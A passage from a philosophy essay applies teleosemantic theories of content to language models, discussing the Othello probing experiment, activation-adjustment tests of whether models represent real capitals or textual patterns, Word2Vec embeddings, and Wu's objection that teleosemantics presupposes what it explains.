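Even if a model's overall task is only to predict text, some of its internal states could be about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words, since some grasp of physics would help predict a physics textbook. Williams gives the example of a model that represents the real capitals and then adjusts its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. This is a good reply to the argument that truth can't be the standard for any internal state. A vervet's call can be false even though natural selection doesn't reward truth as such either.

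It is harder to show that a model works this way. Researchers have found that the activations for colour words form a pattern that roughly matches the similarities between the colours. But words for similar colours may also occur in similar sentences, so the pattern could come from the text alone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that two models can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property. Landau and Keren also report that larger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that many apparent similarities between models disappeared when researchers corrected for this.

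Goldstein and Levinstein rely on a stronger case, a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they altered those activations, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so it was using this information. But the list of moves determines the position on the board. Every fact about the board is therefore also a fact about the text, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the model represents the board or the text.

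To separate them, we need cases where text and world differ. Texts about Australia may mention Sydney more often than Canberra, for instance. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations so that they match either the real capitals or the patterns in text more closely, and then checking which adjustment makes the model more successful. Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented):

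| Adjustment | Effect on predicting text | Effect on giving true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the real capitals | 1 per cent better | 6 per cent better |
| Closer to the patterns in text | 4 per cent better | 3 per cent worse |

If the model has only been pre-trained, success means accurate prediction, and the structure represents patterns in text. If fine-tuning has trained it to give true answers, the second column applies, and the same structure represents the capitals. The structure's content could therefore change during fine-tuning even if the structure stayed the same.

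The test may be partly circular, though. If we score a model by truth, moving its activations towards the true capitals will tend to raise its score even if the structure never tracked those capitals before. Weakening an existing match seems more informative, because it shows what that match contributes.

In a 2023 experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues moved a model's activations away from those that fitted a city's real location, and the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that the models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true. They also didn't test the rival explanation that the activations matched patterns in text.

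### What a word embedding describes

Some language models are so simple that they have little room for an intermediate step about the world. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, published in *Mind & Language*, Mallory applies a receiver-based theory to Word2Vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2Vec produces *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a network.

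In one version of Word2Vec, the network receives a word and predicts the words around it. One set of weights turns the word into its embedding, and a second set turns the embedding into a probability for each word that might appear nearby. The first set is the natural candidate for the sender, and the second for the receiver.

We can now ask when the receiver succeeds. Suppose that "cup" appears near "coffee" in 30 per cent of the passages that contain "coffee", and for simplicity consider only whether it appears. If the network gives "cup" a probability *p*, its average loss is

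−0.3 log₂ p − 0.7 log₂ (1 − p).

This comes to 1.10 if *p* is 0.1, 0.88 if *p* is 0.3 and 1.00 if *p* is 0.5. The loss is lowest when *p* equals the actual frequency. The embedding therefore succeeds when it leads the receiver to the right frequencies, and whether anyone drinks coffee from cups matters only insofar as it affects what people write. This is why Mallory concludes that an embedding's descriptive content is a fact about the contexts in which a word appears.

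Mallory classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, like the vervet's eagle call, because an embedding would both describe a word's contexts and direct the receiver to predict them. Mallory also argues that changing an embedding in a regular way changes its content in a regular way, as in the bee dance. In a well-known example, subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the embedding for "queen". On Mallory's account, this change should correspond to a difference in the contexts in which words appear, such as appearing near "she" more often than "he", and not directly to a difference between men and women.

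This result depends on taking prediction as the purpose. Engineers also copy finished embeddings into other programs, where they are useful because they reflect what words mean. Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the shared goals of the system and its users. If the designers wanted embeddings that captured meaning, their intentions might give the embeddings contents about meaning. A selected-effect theory supports Mallory's answer for the original network, because prediction shaped the numbers. Its implications for the copies are less clear, because people kept those for another reason.

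### Whether teleosemantics assumes what it should explain

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) objects that teleosemantics can't explain how representation first arose. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation. But under teleosemantics, a state qualifies for content only if some other mechanism already uses it to guide behaviour, and Wu argues that this organised use is part of what needs explaining. Relying on it would be like citing genetic replication to explain how the first replicator appeared.

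Wu's objection concerns why a state represents at all, not why it has its particular content. Even if the objection is right, we could still use the success of an agent's actions to work out the content of states that we already know to be representations.

Signalling games and trained networks suggest a reply to the objection. In a signalling game, the sender and receiver can start with random rules, so the receiver acts on signals before they mean anything. Word2Vec's second set of weights likewise acts on the embeddings from the start of training, before they reflect anything about words. The theory requires one mechanism to affect another, but the second doesn't have to treat the signal as being about something.

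Wu objects that a similar proposal explains how states with certain causes and effects arise, but not why they count as representations. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that being a representation just is having the right history and use. Wu may reject that definition, but the dispute is then about whether the definition is correct, and the charge of circularity is much weaker.

Wu also wants more from a representation than many defenders of teleosemantics do. A system with the kind of representation Wu is interested in should follow content even where the content departs from statistical patterns. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did badly in such cases. Those models were much weaker than current ones, but Wu says the philosophical argument doesn't depend on these studies.

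Wu also requires a mistake to count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only for an observer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show why this requirement is difficult to apply to a network. They discuss networks that judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, as when the objects within each pair match. Suppose a network does this by comparing the objects within each pair, but treats one unequal pair as equal. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair, but a more complicated procedure, with an exception for that pair, describes the network perfectly, and by that description it has made no mistake.

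Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler procedure could still be the right description if the larger system treats the response as an error and tends to correct it. Gradient descent does this during training, but once training stops, the network may repeat the mistake indefinitely. On a selected-effect theory it is still a mistake, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Whether the network meets Wu's requirement is harder to say, because the program that calculated the loss was never part of the network.
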